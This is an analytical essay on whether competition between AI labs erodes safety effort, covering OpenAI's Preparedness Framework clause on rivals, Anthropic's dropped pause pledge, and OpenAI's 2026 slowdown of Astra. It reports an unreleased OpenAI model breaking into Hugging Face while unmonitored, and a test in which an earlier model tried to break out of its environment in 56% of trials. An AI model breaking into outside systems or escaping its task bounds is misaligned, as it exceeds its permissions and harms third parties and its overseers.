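Time spent on safety tests is the most direct measure of effort, but companies seldom publish it. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The models predict this when rivals are close behind, but the reports do not show that rivals were the reason.

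*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published that month, gave a different explanation. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. Those tests might check in days what once took people months, or they might miss faults that an expert would have found. A researcher would have to know what each review covered to tell which was true. OpenAI's explanation does not rule out competition either, since the company may have wanted to release more often because its rivals did.

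There is better evidence that companies speed up research because of a rival, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem. But that case does not show a company skipping a safety test or bringing a release forward.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. The 2025 version has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make known kinds of severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could make new kinds of severe harm possible, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. A group of senior safety staff reviews these safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

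OpenAI also added a clause about its competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it promises to

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- say publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

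Fortune (2025) described this clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause's conditions make it narrower than Fortune's summary suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

A company that follows such a clause is a little like a player in the race experiment who starts with safe development and then copies the rival. Whether this makes the race safer depends on the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the threat of a response keeps each firm from speeding up. OpenAI's clause could deter a rival in the same way if a less cautious OpenAI would leave the rival worse off. A rival that did not care about that, or had never intended to be careful, would lower its safeguards anyway, and OpenAI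 might then lower its own.

The third condition is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives criminals all the help they need to break into a hospital's computers, a second model with the same ability adds little danger. But if each company's model has an independent 10% chance of causing an accident, the second model raises the chance of at least one accident from 10% to 19%.

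OpenAI would also have to judge its rival's safeguards from outside. A release is public, but much of the work that makes it safe is hidden. A company that underestimates that work could wrongly conclude that its rival was careless and lower its own standards in response.

In February 2026, for a similar reason, Anthropic removed its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's revised policy, in which the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

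This is good evidence that competition can change a company's policy, because Anthropic itself cites what rivals might do. But it is only the company's explanation, and it does not show that Anthropic then spent less on safety. The argument also works only for a company that is more careful than its rivals. Several companies may believe they are more careful than the others, and each will have a reason not to stop.

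In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its obligations under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company must normally obey the law even if its rivals are careless, so the clause about competitors matters mainly for those extra practices.

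### When OpenAI slowed down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed its work without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model at the time. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

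Soon afterwards, internal tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI told Axios on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it disclosed three kinds of effort:

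- It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It was holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It had started to monitor far more of its models' activity during training and testing, which added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity used.

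The 20% in the last of these applies only to the monitored activity, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If that activity took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use another 6%, which would still be a large expense for a company that spends billions on chips.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on September 3, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how long the pause delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier date. If the two-week pause delayed it by two weeks, and Astra's appeal fell by 7% a week, like that of a typical frontier version in Zhang and colleagues' sales data, Astra lost about 14% of the market share it could have had.

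OpenAI's two accounts cite the break-in and the test results as reasons for the delay, not competition. The government may also have influenced the company, since the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans.

The episode shows that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down alone. OpenAI may have paused because it feared another accident, even if its rivals were close, or because it knew it was well ahead and had little to lose by pausing. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI compared with its rivals' unreleased models, so they cannot tell which theoretical model the episode supports. It is also unknown whether any rival tested for longer because OpenAI had paused.

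Written policies were a poor guide to what the companies did that year. OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival, but it slowed down. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but two months later it kept Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI then announced that it would revise its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life, starting with sealed-off environments for research.

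### Do companies compete on safety?

If customers rewarded safety, competition would push companies to provide more of it. OpenAI published results that make Astra look much safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a very hard task and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, tried to break in in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

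These are outcomes, but only in OpenAI's own tests. They compare Astra with an older OpenAI model, so they do not help a customer choose between OpenAI and a rival. They also do not show that OpenAI improved the model to win customers, since it designed the second test in response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some of Astra's safeguards make it less useful. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. Customers who need those abilities have a reason to try a competitor.

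Companies nevertheless seem to expect some reward for appearing careful. When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June 2026, its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' and users' intentions. Anthropic brought outside evaluators into the company in October, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement a month later.

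In that sequence, one company may have been matching the other in a contest over safety. But both had recently had embarrassing incidents with their models and faced possible regulation, so they might have done the same without each other's example. Clearer evidence of such a contest would be a company matching a rival's precaution when no accident or government had prompted it, or losing customers to a rival with better safety results.
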